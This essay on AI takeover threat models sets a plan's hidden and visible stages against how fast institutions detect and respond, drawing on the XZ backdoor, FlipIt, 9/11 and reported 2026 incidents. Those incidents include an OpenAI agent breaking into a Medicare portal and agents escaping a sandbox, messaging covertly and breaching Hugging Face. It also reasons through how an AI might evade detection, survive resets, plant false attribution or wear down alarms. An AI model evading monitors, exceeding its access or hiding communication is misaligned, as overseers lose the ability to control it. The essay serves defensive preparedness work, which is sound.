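The visible stage began with the first tampered release. The attack code was hidden in test files that were hard to read, and a modified script in the release package put it into the finished program. The step was both observable and recognisable, because anyone could download the package and compare the script with the usual copy, but nobody recognised it for 33 days. By then Jia Tan had been working on the project for almost two and a half years, and the visible stage made up less than 4 per cent of that time.

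For most of those 33 days, people were looking at symptoms of the attack. The backdoor caused the errors reported on 4 March, but they looked like an ordinary bug, and Jia Tan supplied an ordinary-looking fix. Freund later wrote that he had found the problem "over the last weeks", so even the person who solved it needed time to recognize an oddity as a hostile act. The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent.

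The response was much faster. Debian, one of the main versions of Linux, went back to an older release of xz on the day Freund raised the alarm. It could do this because the older release was still available and switching to it was routine. Defenders didn't need to know who Jia Tan was, and the timeline identifies the attacker only by that name. If they had needed to trace the attack before acting, $R$ would have been far longer than a day. But whoever was behind the name remained free to try again elsewhere.

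$D + R$ was therefore about 34 days. According to *XZ Utils Backdoor*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, the discovery came weeks before the tampered code would have entered both Debian and Red Hat Linux. $V$ was thus 33 days plus some weeks, long enough for the defenders to win. But they won because one engineer investigated a fault that others had let pass, so this case gives little reason to expect defenders to win next time.

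One could start the visible stage earlier. The strangers who pressed Collin in 2022 used email addresses that apparently existed nowhere else on the internet, and the attacker probably invented these people. If their emails count as the first recognisable step, $D$ was 706 days rather than 33.

An invented example shows why that reading asks too much of the people involved. Suppose 1,000 volunteers a year take over small software projects, and one of them is an attacker. Strangers apply this kind of pressure before every hostile handover and before 5 per cent of honest ones. An investigator would have to look into about 51 cases to find the one attacker. If a second warning sign were just as rare among honest handovers, and unrelated to the first, only three or four volunteers would show both. Two weak signals can be worth acting on when neither is alone, but only if somebody has both, and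 Wohlstetter found that nobody did before Pearl Harbor.

The backdoor also came close to failing without anyone discovering it. It reached the program that handles remote logins through another component, which loaded the compression library. On 29 February 2024 a developer proposed removing that link as part of an effort to make the component smaller. Cox writes that the change would apparently have defeated the attack, and mentions a security researcher's speculation that the proposal made the attacker hurry. If the change had come a few months earlier, two years of work on the attack might have failed, and Linux developers might never have known about it.

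### How long intruders go undetected

XZ Utils is one case. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins for other organisations, provides broader figures. Its main measure is *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder is present before being detected. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median was 14 days for the cases it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Of the cases in these data, the North Korean ones are most like the insider cases that cause trouble for physical security, because the company itself gives the workers their access.

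Dwell time is the most direct measure available of how long an intruder can go unrecognised, but it doesn't correspond exactly to the hidden stage. It starts with the break-in, which somebody reading the right log could often recognise as hostile, so a large part of it is usually $D$.

The 14-day figure partly reflects how long intruders want to stay. Ransomware criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to announce themselves. The attacker was the first to tell the victim in 44 per cent of ransomware cases. Across all cases, organisations discovered the evidence themselves in 52 per cent, heard first from the attacker in 14 per cent, and heard first from another outsider in 34 per cent. Espionage cases are a better guide to a hidden takeover plan, since spies gain nothing by being noticed.

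Even the 122-day figure probably understates how long spies can hide, because it comes only from detected cases. Suppose investigators find 100 spies, half of them within 122 days, and never find another 100. Then only a quarter of all the spies were found within 122 days, and the true median dwell time is longer than the longest case on record. Nobody knows how many spies go undetected, so the figure can't be corrected.

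The records of detected cases are incomplete too. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, and some intruders erase them. If the evidence of the original break-in is gone, investigators may have to date the intrusion from the oldest surviving trace, which makes it look shorter than it was. A rising number of intrusions also makes the typical case look shorter, because the intrusions that took longest to discover in 2025 began in earlier years, when there were fewer. Mandiant's cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because organisations don't hire it for every infection that antivirus software removes within minutes, so many of the quickest detections are left out.

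Intruders stay hidden longest in places where defenders seldom look. Those who used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that routers and similar devices usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on their computers. An AI trying to hide would have the same reason to choose such places.

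### The odds of staying hidden

The main objection to ignoring the length of the hidden stage is that a plan must first get through that stage undetected. A plan that would beat the defenders in its last two days is no use to an AI if somebody exposes it in its second year.

The simplest way to estimate this risk is to assume a constant *hazard*, meaning that an intruder who is still undetected has the same chance of discovery each day, however much time has passed. The probability of remaining undetected for $t$ days is then

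$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{h}$$

where $\lambda$ is the hazard per day and $h$ is the time in which defenders find half of the remaining intruders. If $h$ is 122 days, the hazard is about 0.57 per cent a day. After a year,

$$S(365) = 2^{-365/122} \approx 0.13$$

so about 13 per cent of intruders would still be undetected. After five years it would be about one in 32,000. On these figures the invented five-year plan, in which copies of an AI hide access in banks and ministries, would almost certainly fail before its final two days.

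The result depends heavily on assumptions that the data can't settle. For example, some intruders are more careful than others. Suppose that in every 122 days, defenders find three quarters of the remaining clumsy intruders and a quarter of the remaining careful ones. If the two groups start out equal in size, defenders still find half of all intruders in the first 122 days, but 22 per cent last a year instead of 13. Defenders tend to find the clumsy ones first, so the average hazard falls over time.

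| Assumption | Undetected after 1 year | Undetected after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half found every 122 days | 13% | 0.003% |
| Equal numbers of clumsy and careful intruders, overall median 122 days | 22% | 0.7% |
| Constant hazard with an average of 393 days, as for BRICKSTORM | 40% | 1% |
| Half never found, the rest as in the first row | 56% | 50% |

The last row matters most for a takeover plan. Mandiant's data cannot rule out that case, and a capable AI would try to be among the intruders that nobody finds.

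The number of footholds matters as well as the time. If an AI keeps ten independent footholds, each with the same hazard of discovery, and finding any one leads defenders to the rest, the plan's total hazard is ten times that of a single foothold. Half of such plans would be exposed within about 12 days, and roughly one in a billion would last a year. If finding one foothold reveals nothing about the others, having ten makes the plan more likely to survive, because it can lose several and continue. A large plan's survival therefore depends heavily on whether defenders follow up a discovery. For the engineers who removed the XZ backdoor, following up would have meant looking for Jia Tan's work in other projects.

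The objection is correct, then, but the hazard determines only how likely a plan is to reach its visible stage unexposed. A low chance of that would help the defenders, but it wouldn't help them respond any faster to a plan that did reach that stage.

### Traces left by time and traces left by work

Jia Tan's record suggests that the hazard of discovery varies with what the attacker does, which a constant hazard leaves out. If defenders had found half of the remaining plotters every 122 days, Jia Tan would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting the 848 days before the tampered release. The hazard during that period was probably much lower, because the patches were good and a reviewer would have found little to object to. It rose when Jia Tan published the tampered release.

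Some risks of discovery do accumulate with time. While a false company exists, an auditor may pick it for inspection, and while hidden code sits on a server, an engineer may come across it. Other risks come with each action. Every forged document, bribed official or break-in is a separate chance of a mistake, whether the plan takes a year or a week. If $\mu$ is the risk per day, $q$ the chance that one action exposes the plan, $T$ the length of the hidden stage and $N$ the number of risky actions, the probability of staying hidden is

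$$e^{-\mu T}\,(1-q)^N$$

Working faster reduces $T$ but not $N$. Suppose a plan must stay hidden for a year and has a 13 per cent chance of staying hidden that long. If all the risk comes from elapsed time, an AI that does the same work ten times as fast raises the chance to 81 per cent. If all the risk comes from the actions, the chance stays at 13 per cent. If the risk is split evenly between the two, the chance rises to 32 per cent.

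Hurrying can also make each action easier to detect, which means a higher $q$ in the formula. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) observes that well-funded attackers usually advance slowly and stealthily, because a small footprint lowers the risk of detection. An employee who copies 30 files a day looks normal, while one who copies a year's worth overnight may set off an alarm. An attacker who could work faster might therefore choose not to, at least for the parts of the plan that other people can see.

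The number of traces also depends on the type of action. An attacker who steals a *decryption key*, which unlocks other people's messages, can read them for years without changing anything. A *signing key*, which proves who wrote a message, is riskier to use because the attacker has to send a forged message, which the recipient may find odd or the key's owner may disown. An AI that only had to listen during its hidden stage could therefore act often and leave few traces, but one that had to give orders in somebody else's name would leave a trace each time.

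### Ending a hidden stage that nobody has noticed

Defenders can also disrupt a plan they haven't discovered. The change that nearly broke the XZ backdoor was made before anyone had found the backdoor, and defenders can make such changes deliberately. FlipIt, a mathematical game, shows how. The computer scientists who devised it called it the game of "stealthy takeover", meaning the takeover of a computer, a password or a network rather than a country.

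An attacker and a defender compete for one resource. Each has a button, and pressing it gives that player control, or keeps it if the player already has it. Neither can see when the other presses. A player finds out who was in control only by pressing, and every press costs something. For the attacker, a press might stand for a break-in. For the defender, it might mean changing a password or reinstalling a server from a clean copy. Each player's benefit is

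$$\beta = \gamma - k\alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the fraction of time the player controls the resource, $\alpha$ is the average number of presses per day, and $k$ is the cost of a press, measured in days of control.

Suppose a break-in is worthwhile to an attacker only if it gives more than ten days of control, and the defender resets the system every 14 days. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule breaks in at a random point between two resets and keeps control for seven days on average. That is too short to justify the break-in, and breaking in more often would only increase the loss, so the attacker does best by not attacking. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender can deter an attacker entirely by resetting often enough, but that this is worthwhile only if resets take far fewer resources than break-ins.

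In one version of the game, an attacker who presses the button learns exactly when the defender last did, and can soon work out a fixed schedule. The attacker can then break in just after each reset and keep control for nearly 14 days, when anything over ten makes a break-in worthwhile. The defender can respond by resetting at random, with intervals drawn from an exponential distribution, so that knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next. The attacker's best strategy is then to break in at regular intervals. If the resets still average one every 14 days, the best interval for the attacker in the example is about 35 days, which gives control of the system 37 per cent of the time instead of nearly all of it. If the defender resets every nine days, breaking in isn't worthwhile even with perfect timing, because it yields less than ten days of control on average.

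The game's important feature for takeover plans is that a reset works even if the defender doesn't know there is an intruder. Changing a stolen password locks the thief out even if the owner never learns of the theft. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) apply the game's lessons to passwords, encryption keys and *virtual machines*, which are simulated computers that an operator can easily delete and rebuild from a clean copy. If operators rebuild a machine every 30 days, an intruder can't carry out a plan that requires holding that machine continuously for 40 days.

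An AI could break in again after each reset, but it would then have to act repeatedly instead of waiting quietly. Holding access for five years against monthly resets takes about 60 break-ins. If each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the plan, the plan has about a 30 per cent chance of staying hidden through all of them. Working faster doesn't help much, because the number of break-ins depends on the reset schedule.

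The result that attackers give up applies less well to takeovers. FlipIt describes a struggle that never ends, and van Dijk and colleagues distinguish an attacker who wants lasting control from one with "a one-time mission". A successful takeover ends the game, because the defenders can no longer reset anything. An AI might accept any number of break-ins that weren't worth the effort in themselves for one success that humans could never reverse. A plan that needs only 20 days of continuous access could also fit between two monthly resets.

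To remove an attacker, a reset has to cover everything the attacker controls. According to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several resources because real systems seldom consist of one. An intruder who holds two servers can use the second to retake the first after a reset. Resetting everything at once would prevent this, but it might shut down the service the machines provide.

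Reinstalling a system removes a backdoor only if the copy being installed doesn't contain it. If Jia Tan's release had become part of the standard version of Linux, every operator who reinstalled from that version would have put the backdoor back. A misaligned AI system poses the same problem. Rebuilding the server it runs on removes any files and programs it has hidden there, but if its goals are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, reloading those weights restores the goals too.

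## How long institutions take to act

Once defenders recognise a hostile step, they still have to stop the plan. In January 1961, while diplomats were arguing over how inspectors could catch violations of arms-control treaties, the strategist Fred Iklé published *After Detection – What?* in *Foreign Affairs*. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that catching a violation achieves little unless a response is ready to follow. Even excellent inspectors won't deter a government from breaking a treaty if it expects the other side to do very little on finding out.

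On 7 March 1936, German troops marched into the Rhineland, a border region that two treaties required Germany to keep free of soldiers. Hitler announced the move the same day, so the detection time $D$ was close to zero. France and Britain protested, but they had no joint plan for removing the troops. The troops stayed, so the response period $R$ never ended.

Iklé wrote about deterrence, and an AI that expected to win might not be deterred by the consequences. His argument still applies to stopping a plan, because a shorter $D$ helps only defenders who can act on what they find.

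### The parts of a response

In the earlier comparison between a five-year plan and a four-month plan, the defenders took one week to recognise the attack and two weeks to respond. Suppose those two weeks break down like this:

| Part of the response | What defenders do | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find out what has happened and which systems the AI controls | 2 days |
| Attribution | Establish who or what is behind it | 6 days |
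| Authority | Find somebody entitled to order a response | 1 day |
| Agreement | Choose a measure | 2 days |
| Execution | Carry it out | 3 days |

The response has a critical path, just as the plan does. If officials look for the person in authority while investigators are tracing the attack, the response takes 13 days instead of 14. If they choose a measure that would be right no matter who is behind the attack, they can act before the tracing is finished, and the response takes eight days. If they have settled in advance who decides and what that person will order, only assessment and execution remain. The response then takes five days, and $D + R$ falls from 21 days to 12.

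Much of the time an institution takes to respond is spent waiting. If staff check an inbox once every 24 hours, a message waits 12 hours on average before anyone reads it. A warning that passes through five such inboxes is delayed by an average of two and a half days, even if everyone deals with it as soon as they see it.

### 11 September 2001

According to the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed first proposed to Osama bin Laden in 1996 that they attack the United States with hijacked aircraft. Bin Laden approved the plan in late 1998 or early 1999, and the first two hijackers reached California in January 2000. The attack took 109 minutes, from the first hijacking at about 8:14 a.m. to the last crash at 10:03 a.m.

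The visible stage arguably began earlier, on 16 August, when the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member whose behaviour had alarmed staff at a flight school. That would have given defenders 26 days. But one suspicious flight student was not enough to reveal a plan to fly four airliners into buildings, and the hijackings were the first steps that anyone could have recognised as hostile without combining several clues.

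The military's north-eastern air defence sector was responsible for sending fighters. The Commission reconstructed when it heard about each flight.

| Flight | Hijacking | Air defence told | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | about 8:14 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | 9:34, as missing | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

The air defense sector had nine minutes' notice of the hijacking of American 11, the most it had for any plane that day. It had that much only because air traffic controllers in Boston ignored the official procedure and telephoned the military directly. Under the procedure, a request for fighters went up through the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), across to the Pentagon, and back down to an air base. The procedure was based on the assumption that a hijacked aircraft would stay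 easy to find and that there would be time to consult. Even with the direct call, the fighters took off at 8:53, after the plane had crashed.

For United 93, controllers followed the chain of command. A controller heard sounds of a struggle at 9:28, and word of the hijacking reached FAA headquarters at 9:34. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and learned that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49, the FAA's command centre asked headquarters whether to consider sending fighters. The reply was, "Oh, God, I don't know." Senior officials were still discussing the question at 9:53, ten minutes before the plane crashed.

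On 11 September 2001, between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to shoot down an approaching aircraft. It was apparently United 93, which had already crashed. The order reached the air defence sector at 10:31, but officers there didn't pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York because they weren't sure what the pilots should do with it. The military response was therefore delayed first by the wait for authorisation and then by uncertainty about how to carry out the order.

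The passengers on United 93 responded much faster. The plane had left more than 25 minutes late, so by the time hijackers took it over, two other hijacked planes had hit the World Trade Center. Passengers and crew phoned people on the ground, heard about the attacks and worked out that the hijackers did not intend to land. They voted on what to do, and at 9:57, 29 minutes after the hijacking, they attacked. The hijackers crashed the plane six minutes later, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. For this one aircraft, $V$ was about 55 minutes and the passengers' $D + R$ was 35.

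The passengers on United 93 faced hardly any of the delays in the table of parts. They did not need to know which organisation had sent the hijackers. They would carry out their own decision, and the cockpit was at the other end of the cabin. Passengers on the earlier flights were just as close, but most had no way of knowing that their hijacking was different from those of previous decades. The passengers on United 93 learned this from phone calls, so the information did not have to pass through any organisation.

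### Disease outbreaks and the 7-1-7 target

Public health has better data on how quickly institutions usually respond than a single morning can provide, because officials deal with outbreaks constantly and have begun to measure their response times. In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and colleagues proposed the *7-1-7 target*. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within one day of detecting it, and complete seven early response actions within seven days after that. These actions include sending investigators, confirming the disease in a laboratory, treating patients while preventing further infections, and setting up a body to coordinate the work.

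In a 2023 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Bochner and colleagues tested the target on 41 past public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

| Target | Events that met it |
|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 22 (54%) |
| Notification within 1 day | 29 (71%) |
| Early response within 7 days | 20 (49%) |
| All three | 11 (27%) |

Each target looks achievable on its own, but about three quarters of the 41 events missed at least one. If success at each stage were independent of success at the others, about eight events would have met all three targets. Eleven did, which may mean that some health systems are faster at every stage, but with so few events the difference could be chance.

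Bottlenecks in detection were mostly at clinics and hospitals. Delays in notification and response arose most often at the intermediate level of districts and states, so better diagnosis in clinics would do little to reduce them.

An outbreak is easier to respond to than a misaligned AI in one respect, since a virus doesn't speed up or change its route because officials have detected it. The target is also less demanding than stopping a takeover plan, since completing the early actions means only that a response is under way. However, several of these countries have poorly funded health services, and a rich government might move faster in an obvious emergency.

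### An AI agent in an Australian government portal

A case from 2026 shows the same handovers when the intruder is an AI system. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had asked an internal *agent* (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

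Emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament provide most of the dates, in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
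| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 14 September | The team starts checking whether the weakness is real | 87 |
| 15 September | The team confirms it | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June, the date given by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. It was still 18 June in the United States when the break-in happened.

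Services Australia confirmed the weakness after 88 days. OpenAI had no record of the incident for the first 54. Its staff found it by going back over billions of test and training runs, possibly somewhat before 12 August. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency, which then took five days to confirm the weakness.

Much of those five days was spent waiting. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the message sat there for almost 36 hours until a "daily sweep". The team found it on a Friday afternoon and began validating it on Monday. OpenAI had described the problem as a "security vulnerability", which was accurate but made the email look like the reports the inbox was set up to receive. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese later told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that both the delay and the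 manner of notification were unacceptable. By the end of September OpenAI had apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

The nine days it took to inform the prime minister's office probably did not delay the repair. Services Australia's staff had the authority to repair their own portal, and they were already fixing and hardening their systems on 14 September, before they had finished confirming the problem. The nine days would have mattered if the response had needed something only the national government could order, such as cutting off a foreign company's access to Australian networks.

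The case is also a poor measure of how people would behave in an emergency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had kept any access to the portal or seen patients' records, so by September there may have been nothing left to stop, and nobody had much reason to work through the weekend. But the first recognisable step of a takeover plan could look equally minor, and it would then get the same ordinary response, with a daily sweep and a pause for the weekend. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tested both companies' response times under more pressure.

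### When the response depends on who did it

Services Australia could repair its portal without worrying about who had attacked it, but governments facing a larger attack might have to work out who was responsible, as participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise found.

Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

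The crisis in the game came in two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later. By then the government had established that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, and the agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

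In the first turn the participants wanted to know above all who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for policies that would be hard to combine. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for moving forces to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the two countries would have to cooperate at once to lock down networks.

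The participants also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, which the researchers call *no-regret* options. Defenders could take these without waiting to find out who was behind an attack. The participants suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures might not be enough. Isolating a few data centres could slow an AI that has spread around the world, but the participants thought that stopping it would take international cooperation, which again raised the question of China.

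Besides the problem of attribution, participants in every run doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of connected machines. Private companies own most of them, many come from abroad, and nobody had a list of which were most vulnerable. In one run participants pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and internet links needed to organise the response. In two runs some participants wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

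The exercise's designers withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and revealed it after a game week, so the exercise did not measure how long attribution takes. They also intended the culprit to be uncertain, which makes it less surprising that participants kept asking who it was. A more informative result was that experienced people could not find a single policy that suited all the suspects. An AI could exploit this by leaving false evidence pointing to a foreign government. The evidence would not need to convince anyone if it kept the culprit in doubt until the plan had finished.

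### How fast the last resorts would work

Carrying out a decision can be slow even after leaders have agreed on it. Most of Vermeer's last resorts against a rogue AI, for example, require something that is hard to obtain quickly.

| Measure | How quickly it could work | Side effects and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the ground | Each pulse acts at once, but explosions over the same region must be spaced out by an unknown interval | Damages power and communications; other nuclear powers could mistake it for an attack and retaliate |
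| Withdrawing the routes that direct internet traffic | Fast, once the government controls nearly all the largest network operators worldwide | Cuts off finance, public safety and industry; an AI might find other routes |
| Shutting down the internet's address directory | Most lookups would fail after about a day | Hurts people more than an AI that can use numerical addresses |
| Disconnecting cables and exchange points | Complete disconnection is impossible on any useful timescale | Slows traffic without stopping it |
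| Releasing AI tools to compete with the rogue AI or hunt it down | Unknown, because the tools do not exist | Humans could lose control of them too |

A response can be slow even when the weapon acts instantly, as the electromagnetic pulses show. The strongest effects of each explosion cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere needs time to recover between explosions. Before the first one, the United States would have to persuade other nuclear powers that it was not starting a war, which might take longer than everything else. Even then the pulses might not work, since a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside.

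The address directory, or domain name system, is a more realistic target. It translates website names into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its central servers, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so disabling the central servers would take about a day to have an effect, and a capable AI could keep copies too.

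Physically disconnecting the internet would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites. A partial disconnection might be enough, because a small number of exchange points carry a large share of the traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest, along with key groups of undersea cables, could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain.

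Shutting down the internet would also contain the AI without removing it. People would then have to find and delete every copy without using the internet. The shutdown could give them more time by lengthening $V$, but it would also lengthen whatever remained of $R$.

These limits follow partly from Vermeer's assumptions. The study leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, and it rules out any response that requires long negotiations after the crisis starts. Negotiating beforehand would speed up responses and also allow governments to coordinate local shutdowns, which would do less damage and might work better.

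### What deadlines can and cannot do

Reporting laws are the most concrete attempt so far to shorten the time between a company discovering a safety incident and others responding to it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

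OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about the Medicare case on 10 September. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have required notice by 15 August, 26 days earlier, and a 15-day deadline by 27 August, 14 days earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, because the clock starts only when the company discovers something. A company that searches its old records less thoroughly therefore has less to report.

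The Californian law would probably not have saved any time. Its definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and there is no sign that the Medicare break-in hurt anyone. Reports also go to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the operators of Australian health portals, and a deadline helps the victim only if somebody has a duty to tell them. This is relevant to the AI safety legislation that the Australian government plans for 2027.

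Short deadlines also have drawbacks. After 72 hours, a company may know that something happened but not what, and an agency that receives many such reports must pick out the serious ones. The European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, addresses this by requiring reports in stages: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month. The early warning can therefore be short and uncertain without misleading anyone.

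### Deciding before the alarm

Even when an incident is reported promptly, the recipient must decide what to do, and there is little to guide that decision for loss of control over AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write down who must escalate what to whom, and practise the procedure regularly.

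Drills reveal problems that look trivial in a written plan. A single drill between OpenAI and Services Australia might have shown that the company had no better contact than a public inbox. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted a private channel to China in place before any crisis, because setting one up during the crisis would take too long. But rehearsing the wrong scenario can do harm. On 11 September, the controllers who gave the military the most warning were those who departed from the FAA's prepared hijacking procedure.

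Authority granted in advance saves more time than practice alone because it removes steps. The FAA's national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in American airspace to land soon after hearing that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Nobody had given such an order before, and he didn't wait for the officials who were still discussing fighter jets. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely. Written authority would let a less confident person give such an order without waiting.

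Sliney's order was expensive, but airlines could resume flying later, whereas a shootdown cannot be reversed. At about 10:30 that morning, people in the White House shelter heard reports of another hijacked aircraft only a few miles away. Cheney believed there was a minute or two left and again authorised fighters to engage the aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake in choosing between acting at once and checking first. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $q$ the chance that a real plan becomes unstoppable during the check, $L$ the loss if it succeeds, and $C$ the cost of responding to a false alarm. If an immediate response would work and the check always gives the right answer, acting at once is better when

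$$p\,q\,L > (1 - p)\,C$$

Suppose one alarm in a thousand is real, taking an hour to check gives a real plan a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, and shutting down a company's models needlessly costs \$10 million. Shutting down without checking is then worthwhile if a successful plan would cost more than about \$1 trillion. An irreversible takeover would surely cost more than that, so by this calculation it is worth shutting down on every alarm.

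Probably no company would keep shutting down at every alarm. With 100 alarms a year, it would spend about \$1 billion annually on shutdowns and stop a real plan once in ten years on average. Managers would probably raise the alarm threshold or switch the rule off long before then. Israel's chief of staff lost credibility after a single false alarm in 1973. An AI that could trigger alarms on purpose might do so until people stopped responding, and then act.

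Institutions can act sooner if the first response is cheap. If pausing one model's access to outside networks for an hour costs \$10,000, acting at once is worthwhile when the potential loss is above about \$1 billion, and 100 false alarms a year would cost \$1 million. A shift engineer could be authorized in advance to order the pause, or software could impose it automatically, while a full shutdown would still need approval from senior staff. The pause only helps if it cuts off something the takeover plan needs. If copies of the AI are already running on other people's computers, disconnecting one company's copy would hinder the plan very little.

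## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, timed

In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The intrusion is the best-documented case of AI agents acting faster than the people who were supposed to contain them, because both companies have published detailed timelines. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

OpenAI ran its agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without direct access to the internet, and let them fetch software packages from an internal server. In May, agents that got stuck on training tasks began leaving messages for one another on this server, which was not meant for communication. By July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Many of its tasks may be impossible. Agents taking the test used the server to cooperate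 and to reach the internet, and then looked for material about the test at Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 May | An agent leaves the first message, asking for a missing file |
| Tuesday 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server. Around the same time, an internal team observes messages and forbidden internet access |
| Saturday 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
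| Saturday 4 July | The agents' heavy use of the server makes it fail |
| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents had taken control of the server, and rebuild it |
| Tuesday 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| Wednesday 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, at 00:06 |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| Saturday 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face *worker*, a program that processes datasets |
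| Early on Sunday 12 July | Agents have administrative access to several *clusters*, groups of computers run as one system |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action in the attack on Hugging Face |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| Sunday 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and contains them |
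| Saturday 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's own timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

### Hugging Face's weekend

The agents went from running a command on one worker to having administrative access on several clusters in under 13 hours. If the first command counts as the first visible step and administrative access as success, that time is $V$ for Hugging Face. The company's $D + R$ was about 46 hours, from 16:07 on Saturday to the last recorded action at 14:14 on Monday, so its response came at least 33 hours too late.

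Starting the clock at 04:38 on Saturday, when the agents obtained the first internal data, would add about eleven and a half hours to both sides' times and leave the 33-hour difference unchanged. Success could also have come earlier. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a single stolen credential gave the agents administrative access to several clusters at 22:43 on Saturday, about six and a half hours after the first command.

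Most of the 46 hours was probably detection time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday, $D$ was at least 32 hours and $R$ at most 14. The company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but like the Army's radar operators at Pearl Harbor, Hugging Face did not recognise the attack it was observing. As noze explains, nobody connected the signals while the attack was going on, and the alerts were given too low a severity.

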